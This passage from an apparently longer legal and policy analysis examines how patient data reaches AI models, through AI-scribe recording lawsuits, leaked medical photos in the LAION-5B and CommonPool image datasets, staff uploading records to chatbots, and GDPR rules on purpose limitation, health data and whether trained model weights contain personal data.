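Hospitals can use contracts to restore limits on how companies use patient data. In *Training AI on health data*, Kennedys, a law firm writing about UK and European law, advises the parties to define which training is allowed, avoid catch-all permissions, and settle whether the company may keep a trained model after the contract ends or must delete it. American hospitals can write similar terms. Health Evolution Forum, an industry group of health executives, published a voluntary framework on de-identified data in product development, the *Trust Framework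 for Accelerating Responsible Use of De-identified Data* (2023). Patients are not parties to these contracts, and HIPAA does not let them sue over breaches of its privacy rule. They would have to complain to the federal health department or find a claim under another law.

### Recorded consultations

Abridge, a Pittsburgh company, sells an app that records medical appointments on the clinician's phone. The app sends the audio to outside servers, where software transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to check. Such products are called AI scribes. They are narrower than general-purpose models because they are built to turn medical conversations into documents. The same conversations would also be useful for training general-purpose models.

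Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio was one of the first children's hospitals in the United States to adopt Abridge. In its announcement, *Dayton Children’s partners with Abridge to enhance care conversations*, the hospital promises less paperwork and more attention for families. It mentions Abridge's commitment to privacy but not whether the company would train models on the recordings.

In November 2026 a mother using the name Jane Doe sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court. Her 52-page complaint alleges that the hospital recorded her children's visits without meaningful informed consent, and that nobody told the family before or during a visit that Abridge was listening (WHIO, *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool*, 2026). Doe's two children have both been patients, and their care included mental health services (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued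 for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, 2026). She alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital left details about model training out of what it told some parents. She wants the court to award damages and bar the hospital from using the tool.

The hospital told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputes the allegations. It would not discuss the specifics but described what it uses as secure and HIPAA-compliant. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about training, because a hospital can comply with HIPAA and still let a vendor reuse de-identified conversations.

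The class is almost certainly still only a proposed one. Van Alstin writes that the case "has been awarded class-action status", while WHIO reports only that somebody has filed a class action. Anyone can file a complaint on behalf of a class, but under the federal rules a judge must then certify the class, after checking among other things that the members' claims raise common questions and that the plaintiff's claim is typical of theirs. Certification normally takes many months, and Van Alstin's article appeared two days after WHIO's.

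Doe could have trouble getting the class certified. Doe alleges that the hospital had adopted Abridge across all its clinics by May 2025, but Van Alstin cites local reporting from around then that about a quarter of its providers were using AI scribes. Some clinicians may also have asked permission while others did not. If so, the hospital can argue that the court would have to examine each family's appointments, much as Google successfully argued that the Royal Free patients were too different from one another. Certification would be easier if the hospital used a standard form or if none of its clinicians asked permission.

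### Sharp HealthCare and the missing evidence on training

A year earlier, a patient named Jose Saucedo had brought a similar suit against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. He alleges that he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his July appointment, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). The notes apparently included statements that he had been told about the recording and had consented. He denies both and blames Abridge's software for inserting the statements automatically. If he is right, Sharp's records of consent are not good evidence that patients consented.

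Saucedo also alleges that the clinic apologised, confirmed the recording and told him it could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. He estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes this class, too, as only proposed. eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the case as still open in April 2026, when patients sued two more Californian health systems.

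Deleting the audio after a month would limit the risk of a leak, but by then a company could have made a de-identified transcript or trained a model on the data.

There is little public evidence on whether Abridge trains on its customers' recordings. In *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, Sisson cites a 2020 statement by Abridge that it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from "fully informed and consenting patients". Sisson could not establish whether the company also trains later models on recordings from client hospitals, and Abridge did not respond to a request for comment. In Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed against the two other systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, the patients' lawyers allege only that the handling of recordings "may involve" access for purposes such as "model improvement". The allegation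 in the Dayton case, as reported, is firmer but unproven.

Abridge's published terms do not resolve the question, because they do not show what Dayton or Sharp agreed to. In its privacy policy, Abridge (2025) states that it processes patients' data "solely on their instruction", meaning the healthcare provider's, and that its contract with each customer governs the details. Such a contract could ban training, or it could allow Abridge to de-identify recordings and keep the result. The terms for individual clinicians are broader and give Abridge a perpetual licence to use the content that clinicians upload for any purpose that its privacy policy and the law allow, although a separate business associate agreement governs identifiable health information. In the terms for its patient app, Abridge claims ownership of de-identified material derived from what patients upload and the right to use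 it for "any lawful business purpose".

Abridge's policy refers patients to their provider's privacy notice, but Sisson found that the notice on Sharp's website dated from April 2003, about fifteen years before Abridge existed. A clinician could explain in person, but Abridge's suggested wording describes "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note". A patient who says yes to that has agreed to a recording for one purpose. If Abridge also uses the conversation to improve its product, the suggested wording omits a use that the patient might have refused.

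Hospitals can ask patients for consent properly. UC San Diego Health, which uses a different company's scribe, told Sisson that it obtains written consent every year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. That consent would still have to mention training to cover a vendor's reuse of the data.

### Where state law goes further

California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. The state's Invasion of Privacy Act allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so if Saucedo's estimate of 100,000 patients were correct and each was unlawfully recorded once, Sharp could in theory owe $500 million. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act restricts disclosure of identifiable medical information without the patient's authorisation, and patients can claim $1,000 for negligent release without proving harm. The law firm Alston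 & Bird notes that these laws may impose duties beyond HIPAA's, so complying with HIPAA is "not a complete shield".

The medical confidentiality act has exceptions, including one for companies that process data on a provider's behalf. Hospitals will probably argue that an AI scribe fits this exception. That argument is weaker if the company also uses the conversations for its own purposes, so the facts about training would matter even in a case mainly about recording.

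In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer alleged that an AI company had intercepted her call to a Domino's restaurant and used recorded calls to improve its own services. WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) explains that the judge let her claims proceed and applied a "capability" test to decide whether the company was a third party to the call. Under that test, a vendor is more likely to count as a third party if it can use a recording for its own purposes than if it can only pass the recording back to its client. If courts apply the test to AI scribes, a hospital could reduce its legal risk by forbidding the vendor to train on recordings. However, the ruling only allowed the case to continue, and other judges may prefer a different test.

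Pennsylvania also generally requires everyone's consent to a recording. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O’Brien, 2026) reports a suit there involving Abridge and Allegheny Health Network.

Recording law helps Doe less in Ohio, where one party's consent is usually enough and a clinician who starts the app has presumably consented. Federal wiretapping law has a similar rule. Ohio patients may have another claim under *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999), in which the Ohio Supreme Court held that patients can sue a hospital for disclosing private medical information to an outsider without authorisation or a legal privilege to do so. The hospital had given patients' registration forms to a law firm, which looked for people whose bills a government benefit might cover. Abridge differs from the law firm because it helps write the medical record, but a court might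 see sending it conversations to improve a product as closer to what the hospital did.

State laws that require telling patients about AI do less to support purpose limitation. Ashoo (2026), a doctor, compares two of them in *Disclosure Without Control*. Texas requires providers to disclose that they use AI in a patient's care. California requires a disclosure on certain AI-generated messages to patients unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults that Ashoo cites, 72% wanted to know if AI took notes at their appointment. But patients who know that AI is taking notes can still be unaware that a company may keep a de-identified copy for training.

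Even in California, the law mostly regulates re-identification once patient data has been de-identified. A 2020 state law requires contracts for the sale or licensing of de-identified patient data to forbid the recipient from re-identifying anyone. It does not require the recipient to use the data only for the purpose for which the patient first gave it.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a hospital may let an AI scribe company train on its patients' conversations, and the cases may never produce such a ruling. Alston & Bird notes that the plaintiffs' main theory concerns the moment of recording, and that lawyers have used the threat of large statutory damages to win settlements from hospitals over tracking software on their websites. A settlement could improve consent forms without revealing what the vendor did with the recordings.

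Patients may also struggle to find out for themselves. In 2026 a judge in Washington state ruled that a patient had no legal right to an AI scribe's recording of an appointment. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge considered the audio administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes.

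## Patient data that reaches AI models without a decision to share it

The Royal Free, the University of Chicago and Dayton Children's Hospital all chose the companies they worked with. Patient data can also reach an AI developer when nobody responsible for it has decided to share it. It may leak onto the web, where people who build training datasets copy it along with other web content, or staff may paste it into a chatbot.

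### The photographs in LAION-5B

In September 2022 a San Francisco artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent photo of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website where people can check whether their pictures are in a dataset used to train image generators. The site returned two before-and-after pictures of her face that a surgeon had taken in 2013. Lapine has a genetic condition that affects her skin, bones and teeth, and the surgeon had been restoring the contours of her face after many operations on her mouth and jaw. Ars Technica confirmed the discovery using records and photos she supplied (*Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set*, 2022).

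The artist's consent form authorised only private use of the pictures by her doctor, which did not include training an image generator. According to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022), she had explicitly refused permission to share them anywhere.

According to Scientific American, it is impossible to know exactly how the pictures got onto the web. Lapine suspects that someone stole them from the surgeon's files after he died in 2018. The magazine quotes the computer scientist Ben Zhao as saying that people misplace data, privacy settings are often lax and leaks are common.

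Ars Technica also found thousands of similar patient photos in the dataset but did not establish how many of the patients had agreed to publication. Some may have, since surgeons do publish before-and-after pictures with permission.

LAION-5B, released by the non-profit LAION, is a list of about five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. LAION did not distribute the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset runs a program that downloads them from those addresses. LAION got the addresses from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web.

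When a friend of Lapine's asked on LAION's chat server how to get the pictures removed, the LAION engineer Romain Beaumont replied that the best way was to ask the website hosting them to take them down. "We are not hosting any of these images," he wrote. He also suggested making a list of web addresses that people training models could choose to skip. LAION had a removal form for Europeans, but it covered a photo of a person only if the attached data included a name. Lapine's pictures did not carry her name, so the form would not have helped her even if she had lived in Europe.

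Beaumont's advice was accurate and somewhat useful, because taking a picture down stops all later downloads from that address, whichever dataset lists it. But it left the work to the patient. Fortune (2024) reported that Common Crawl's director also placed the responsibility elsewhere, telling the Associated Press that LAION should filter what it took. The only person who had accepted the limits in Lapine's consent form was dead, and nobody who later handled her data had seen the form.

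### Why removing the link does not change the model

A developer needs the link only to download the picture for training. As with Ruth's record, the trained model then works without the picture or the list. If LAION deletes the link, developers who use the list afterwards will not get the picture. Those who already downloaded it still have their copies, and the weights of the models they trained on it do not change.

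LAION took the whole dataset offline in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Developers had already trained the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of the original, and neither step changed those models.

Ars Technica asked Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, whether the company could "un-train" its Stable Diffusion model on particular images. He replied that developers could already do something similar by giving the images a negative weight during fine-tuning, but he offered no plan to do this for people like Lapine. Whether such methods remove a person's data is a separate technical question.

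Mostaque also said that the model did not reproduce its training images exactly. Researchers have since extracted near-copies of some images from Stable Diffusion, though nobody appears to have done so with Lapine's. The companies used only parts of the dataset, so it isn't certain that any particular model trained on her pictures. Ars Technica said that many of the medical photos had probably gone into commercial models.

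Lapine said that a leak was bad enough, but "now it's part of a product". Her complaint applies whether or not anyone can recover her face from the model. A developer could fairly reply that two photos among five billion have almost no effect on what a model can do. That eases the worry about disclosure somewhat, but it also means that the developer could have left the photos out with almost no loss of performance, and that the main difficulty would have been finding them.

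### What an audit can find in 12.8 billion images

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION-5B that works the same way and lists 12.8 billion images with captions. Its creators built it from Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022. In April 2025 the researchers tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or one in a thousand. They searched for personal information in the captions and in any text that software could read in the images.

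The evidence on health data is the weakest part of the audit. The software flagged possible medical information about 8,900 times in the captions and 8,200 times in the images. Hong and colleagues found many false alarms among these detections, so multiplying the figures by a thousand would not give a sensible estimate of the medical records in the full dataset. They did find individual cases by hand, including a picture of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs. The parents may well have agreed to that publication, but their consent would not have covered training an image generator.

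In a more careful count of identity data, Hong and colleagues searched for résumés by keyword and found 3,634 images they could download. Of these, 805 showed legible documents that were not obviously fake. For 168 of those, they confirmed that the person existed by matching at least three details to a public profile or news report. Scaled up to the full dataset, that gives an estimated 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability. They also found passports, driving licences and credit cards with their security codes.

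Faces were far more common. CommonPool's download program blurs the faces that its detector has found, although users can turn the blurring off. Hong and colleagues tested the blurring by running a second face detector on 100,000 images and checking by hand the 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face. Of these, 854 contained real human faces. At that rate, the program would leave faces unblurred in at least 100 million images in the full dataset, though most of those faces are small and of low quality. Blurring is probably the most useful protection for a patient in Lapine's position, but it is unreliable.

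These figures are all minimums, because the text search was mainly in English and could miss a picture such as Lapine's, which had no name or medical words in its caption. She found hers by searching with a photo of her own face.

The audit also shows how far Beaumont's advice can help. Every image was available when CommonPool's creators collected it in March 2023, but 21.4% of the downloads failed two years later. Some failures were technical, and the website refused access in about a fifth of the failures. People who downloaded the dataset in 2023 could have obtained those images, and the captions are still in the list for anyone to read.

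The creators of both datasets had tried to set their own purpose for the data. LAION's researchers intended their list for research and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models, but companies trained commercial products on it anyway. CommonPool's creators do not condone using it to train deployed models, but released it under a licence that permits commercial use. People have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so Hong and colleagues could not tell which products, if any, used CommonPool.

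US privacy law does little to restore the limit. California's main consumer privacy law does not cover "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues argue that this exclusion would not apply to a leaked database, because nobody lawfully made it public. That reasoning should help someone whose photos were stolen, but a company downloading billions of images has no practical way to tell stolen photos from ones that patients posted.

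### What happens when staff enter a record

Suppose Ruth's psychiatrist pastes notes about her into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Writing the summary doesn't change the model's weights, so the model itself retains nothing about Ruth for the next user. The company that runs the chatbot has processed her data but has not trained a model on it.

However, the company will often store the conversation, if only so that the psychiatrist can return to it. The company trains a model on stored conversations if it later copies them into a training dataset and uses them to adjust the model's weights. If someone deletes every copy of Ruth's notes before then, the notes cannot affect the next model. Deleting them afterwards removes the text but does not change the weights.

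The company's terms determine whether it may take that later step, and they often differ between types of account. By default in 2025, for example, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, though users could switch this off, and did not train on those from business accounts. Abridge's terms are also looser for individual clinicians than for hospitals. If an employee uses a personal account for work and leaves the default setting unchanged, the company may therefore be able to train on a patient's record without the hospital or the patient having any say.

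### Three incidents in 2026

On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that people it did not name had entered patients' radiology information into AI tools without the patients' permission and against its own policies. According to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026), the information included medical record numbers, scan identification numbers, dates and times, names of facilities and clinicians, diagnoses, treatment plans and past procedures. It did not include patients' names, addresses or financial details, but the data was not de-identified under safe harbor because it still contained record numbers and exact dates.

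Stempniak writes that the people involved entered the data for "processing using machine learning". This could mean that an existing model processed the reports or that researchers were training their own, and he does not specify which. The entries dated from 10 to 20 June, according to *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), which summarises reporting by The HIPAA Journal. Weill Cornell learned of the problem on 6 September, when the data had been in the tools for at least eleven weeks. It then suspended the research and asked for the deletion of all the data.

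An employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026 and may have included names, dates, record and account numbers, departments and drugs given, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). A patient's name, department and drugs can together reveal a diagnosis.

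Bayview told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and asked the company to delete the information. The request to the company matters more, because clearing a user's history does not necessarily remove the company's own copies. It is unclear from the hospital's account how much the company kept, and there is no public evidence that it trained a model on the spreadsheet. Bayview also offered the patients a year of credit monitoring, which might catch identity theft but would not show whether a model was trained on their records.

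The third case is closer to ordinary care. Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into it. OpenEvidence is a tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), which relies on reporting by the news outlet STAT, says that the physician used the tool to support clinical decisions. If so, the physician used the records for the purpose for which patients had shared them. Training a model on them would have been a new purpose, but no evidence has emerged that OpenEvidence did that. It is also unclear whether Monument asked the company to delete anything.

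Monument's chief information officer faced objections to the block, understandably, given how widely doctors use the tool. ICT&health cites a study that counted 271 million queries from more than 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Most may have contained nothing about an identifiable patient, and the study did not measure whether the answers improved care.

Several smaller incidents follow the same pattern. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that someone had inadvertently uploaded a file to an outside AI platform during an ethics-approved study. The file may have held record numbers, dates of birth and some orthopaedic information, and the hospital asked for it to be deleted. In Washington State, an employee of a mental health facility repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included patients' names, diagnoses and drugs. 葉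 reports that the state government wrote to 12 patients' families, and that the facility told the employee to delete the uploads before closing the account. In a HIPAA Journal survey that 葉 cites, 40% of hospital staff had seen colleagues use unauthorised AI tools and 20% admitted using them.

The Loma Linda case is the most worrying for research participants because the study had been through the usual checks. An ethics board can approve a study's purpose, but it has little control over whether researchers enter participants' data into an online AI tool.

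These incidents are evidence of unauthorised disclosure, but not of training. The hospitals may not know what the companies did with the data, and they can find out through a deletion request only if the company answers it fully. A hospital is in a better position if it has agreed terms before its staff start using a tool. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that OpenEvidence extended its enterprise service to every US health system in December 2026, without licence fees. The service includes the business associate agreements that HIPAA requires, but a hospital that signs one would still need to negotiate a ban on training that covers de-identified copies.

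## European data protection law and the trained model

In most of the American disputes, a contract or privacy notice limited the purposes for which the data could be used, and that limit largely ended once somebody had removed the names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, attaches the limit to the personal data itself. Anyone who decides how to use the data must respect the limit, even if they have never dealt with the patient.

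Suppose Ruth's hospital is in an EU country instead of England, and two organisations ask for her psychiatric notes. A university wants to fine-tune a model that predicts when a patient's depression will return. A company wants to add the notes to the pretraining data of a general-purpose chatbot, which it sells to the public.

### Is training compatible with treatment?

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Further processing for scientific research, statistics or archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place.

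The hospital collected Ruth's notes to treat her, so both requests involve a new purpose. An organisation can ask for her consent to the new purpose or rely on a law that permits it. Otherwise, Article 6(4) tells it to consider, among other things:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
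- the nature of the data, in particular whether it includes health data;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The university can usually skip this test because its project is research, and would have a fair chance of passing it anyway. Predicting relapse is close to treating depression. Ruth told her psychiatrist these things in confidence, which counts against any reuse, but the consequences for her are small if the university removes her name and keeps the model on its own machines.

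The company would probably fail. Its chatbot will answer some medical questions, but that relates only weakly to Ruth's treatment, and no patient would expect notes about an overdose to end up in a commercial product. The possible consequences are also worse because millions of strangers can type prompts into the model.

The company can reply that building a new kind of model is research too. The GDPR's preamble gives this some support, since it calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. In April 2026 the EDPB, the body of EU data protection regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. The draft covers commercial research and research that relies on AI, but not the special rules for health data, according to Inside Privacy's *Guidelines 1/2026*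 (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026) reports that an organisation would have to show that its work is genuinely scientific on six factors, including a methodical approach and ethical standards.

On that approach, the company might qualify if it ran a planned experiment on how clinical notes change a chatbot's answers and published the results. Routine pretraining for the next release looks much more like product development. Even if the company qualified, that would cover only the research, so it would need a separate justification for selling a model that still contained Ruth's data.

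It could also try to rely on the exception for statistics, since training turns records into numbers that summarise many people. But under the preamble, the results of statistical processing must not support decisions about any particular person. A relapse model that doctors use on their patients supports such decisions, so even the university would have difficulty making this argument.

Another objection is that a general-purpose model has no "specified" purpose at all. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB's main statement on AI models, does not go that far. It tells regulators to expect some detail from developers about the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether they intend to sell it. It also accepts that developing a conversational agent to assist users can be a legitimate interest. The company could therefore specify its purpose well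 enough for a regulator while telling Ruth almost nothing about what people would do with the model.

### If Ruth signed a consent form

The analysis changes if the university relied on Ruth's consent as its legal basis for collecting the data, as some European researchers do. Under the GDPR, consent must be for one or more specific purposes, but the preamble allows people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" when that fits recognised ethical standards.

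Ruth's consent form named a study of why depression comes back. That consent could cover a relapse model if the team planned the model as part of the study and explained it to her. If colleagues wanted to use the notes for another depression model, they would need a broader consent form or another legal route.

Lawyers disagree about whether the research exception provides that route. Article 5(1)(b) does not distinguish data collected by consent from other data. But the EDPB notes that the compatibility test in Article 6(4) applies only to certain legal bases, and under its 2020 guidelines on consent, organisations should seek further consent for a new purpose unless another legal basis fits the situation better. The stricter reading seems right where the form gave Ruth a choice about the purpose. Asking for her permission and then relying on a rule that makes her answer irrelevant would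 be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's separate duty of fairness.

The company has a simpler problem, because nobody could read "why depression comes back" as permission to build a chatbot.

### The extra condition for health data

Ruth's notes are health data, so processing them requires more than a compatible purpose. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The processing also needs a legal basis under Article 6, as it would for any personal data.

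The hospital relies on the exception for medical care. The university can rely on Ruth's explicit consent or the exception for scientific research, but that exception applies only if EU or national law provides for it and protects the patient's rights.

Commercial developers usually rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis under Article 6. The developer must identify a lawful and clearly stated interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Article 9 has no equivalent exception for health data. It does have an exception for data that a person has made public, but Ruth has not made her notes public, so the company needs her explicit consent or a national research law that covers its project. This requirement is the firmest obstacle to the chatbot in the GDPR, because it applies however broadly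 a regulator reads the word "compatible".

The same rule is very strict on datasets copied from the web. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. On that reading, CommonPool, which includes a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, would be hard to defend legally, as would nearly any other dataset of its size. The EDPB quotes the ruling in its opinion but does not analyse Article 9 or the compatibility test, which are arguably the two provisions that matter most for medical data.

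### Where member states differ

The research exception in Article 9 leaves much of the detail to national law, and member states can add conditions for health data. What the university may do with Ruth's notes therefore depends on the country where she was treated.

Irish researchers generally need a patient's explicit consent to use health data unless a national committee decides that the public interest in the study significantly outweighs the need for consent. A 2024 German law lets a hospital use its treatment records for its own medical research without asking patients, but the hospital generally may not pass the records to anyone else. In Finland, a state authority can permit researchers to use health records without patients' consent.

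A German hospital could therefore train the relapse model in-house on notes that it could not send to the university. The EU's new permit system for health data, the European Health Data Space, should reduce these differences.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

These rules all apply to training. Whether they also apply to the finished model depends on whether its weights contain personal data. If they do, copying the model is another use of Ruth's record and needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose. If they don't, purpose limitation no longer applies once training is over.

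In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection regulator published a discussion paper arguing that large language models keep only numerical relationships between tokens and therefore do not store personal data. The regulator contrasts tokens with identifiers such as IP addresses, which the EU court has treated as personal data because they can point to a particular person. It acknowledges that people have extracted training data from some models but says this may take disproportionate effort.

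Under this view, the GDPR still covers the training, users' prompts and the model's answers. But Ruth could not ask for access to the model or for her data to be removed from it, and unlawful training would not make it unlawful for someone else to use the model.

The EDPB took a different position five months later, after the Irish regulator asked it for an opinion. It considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even when nobody designed the model to reveal it, and that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. A model is anonymous only if two things are insignificant for every person in the training data:

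- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about them from the model directly; and
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to.

When deciding whether a trained model is anonymous, regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from it. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

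Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak. A compressed copy of Ruth's chart also contains no readable names, but nobody would call it anonymous. If her former colleague's prompt about the bakery fire produces output that mentions the overdose, it matters little to Ruth that the model stored the information as relationships between tokens.

The argument about effort is stronger. If an attacker needed a laboratory, months of work and most of Ruth's notes to recover one more sentence, the risk would probably not count under the law's own test. But the effort required depends on the model, and researchers can measure it, so the argument cannot justify a general rule that language models never contain personal data.

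The Hamburg paper's approach avoids a practical problem by regulating what goes into the model and what comes out. If a downloaded model contains even a little health data, anyone who runs it on a laptop for work may be processing health data without a valid exception. Legislators are unlikely to have intended this, and regulators have shown no interest in enforcing it.

The EDPB's test requires the risk to be insignificant for "any data subject", so one memorised record among millions would be enough for a model to fail. The EDPB does not say whether such a model then contains personal data about everyone in the training set or only about the person whose record can be extracted. The narrower reading makes more sense, because reproducing one patient's notes does not reveal anything about the other patients.

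Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. In the same month the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because the weights did not store the photographs. These first-instance rulings concerned different models and laws, but they suggest that judges will look at what a particular model can reproduce.

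The EDPB's view is better overall, mainly because it makes the answer depend on evidence. But if the model leaks nothing, neither view would prevent the sale to an insurer that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine. The developer could sell the model for any purpose under the GDPR.

### The evidence a developer needs

A developer that says its model is anonymous must be able to prove it. The EDPB tells regulators to look first at how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed irrelevant personal data, and whether it considered using anonymous data or replacing identifiers with codes. They should then examine the training method, particularly whether the developer used techniques such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much each piece of training data affects the model.

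Filters that block certain answers offer less protection. They can stop a user who types in a prompt, but someone with a copy of the weights can remove them. The EDPB says that any assessment should consider direct access to the model.

The developer should also have tested its own model by attacking it. These tests include membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given person's data was in the training set, and attempts to make the model repeat or reconstruct training data. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that type of attack, so a model that seems anonymous today may not be once someone finds a better method.

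Finally, regulators should ask for records of who ran the tests, how they ran them and what they found, along with the ratio of training data to weights. The ratio would help Comet, which has too few weights to hold most of its patients' records whole, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has memorized the record of any one patient with an unusual history. If a regulator cannot confirm that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record.

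The EDPB also expects different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. The university's relapse model might therefore count as anonymous on a locked server but not after somebody posts the same weights online. The distinction is sensible because many more people could attack the published weights, but it means a developer cannot rely indefinitely on a single test.

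### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

If the company trains its chatbot on Ruth's notes without a valid legal basis, her regulator can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion is not possible, the regulator can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, taking into account the seriousness of the breach, the risk to patients, and the cost and feasibility of alternatives such as retraining.

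A regulator would probably hesitate to order a developer to destroy a chatbot worth billions because its training data included a few thousand psychiatric notes. It would have less reason to hesitate over a small clinical model trained mostly on those notes, because the developer could replace the model at little cost and most of what the model does would depend on the notes.

What happens to later uses depends on who is using the model and whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB describes three situations.

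If the company uses the model itself and the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training counts against the company when it tries to justify the later use. According to the EDPB, whether the later use is lawful depends on the facts of each case.

If a hospital buys the model and personal data remains in it, the hospital must make its own appropriate check. It should ask where the training data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check must be more thorough when the risk to the people in the data is greater. This could help patients such as Lapine, whose photos probably reached LAION-5B through a leak, but only if the developer discloses its training data, which developers seldom do.

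If the company has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it. The unlawful training should then not affect whether later use by the company or a buyer is lawful. The GDPR would still cover new personal data that users type in.

The EDPB reaches the same conclusion as Hamburg on this last situation. This gives developers an uncomfortable incentive to train first, remove the traces and keep the benefit. The EDPB responds that regulators can still take action over the original training, and it lists deleting a model among the possible measures. It does not discuss whether deletion would be proportionate for a model that no longer contains anyone's data. Some countries have stricter rules. Italian law, for instance, forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

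The three situations concern only training that lacked a legal basis. The EDPB expressly leaves other breaches aside, so it does not directly address a company that had a legal basis but broke a promise about what the data would be used for.

### EDPS v SRB: personal for one holder, anonymous for another

The company might avoid most of these rules if Ruth's notes did not count as personal data when the company held them. In September 2025, the Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed bank.

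The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on its decisions. It filtered and grouped the comments, then passed some to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a code, and only the SRB could match the code to a name. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged the EDPS's decision in court.

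*The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) explains that the judges held coded data to be personal data only for recipients with realistic means of identifying the people it describes. But the judges also held that the SRB's duty to tell people about recipients depended on whether the SRB itself could identify those people when it collected their comments. It could, so it should have told them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

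Under the ruling, data protection law still fully binds the hospital in Ruth's case. The hospital holds the key to the codes, so her notes remain personal data in its hands, and it must justify sending them to the company and tell her about it. If sending them is incompatible with the purpose of treating her, the hospital breaks the law, even if the company could never find out who she is.

The company may be in a better position, but its argument is weaker than Deloitte's. Deloitte received sorted comments about a bank, while psychiatric notes are full of details such as the bakery fire. A company with access to local news could identify Ruth from such a detail without the key. Its argument would be stronger if it received only coded events like those Comet uses.

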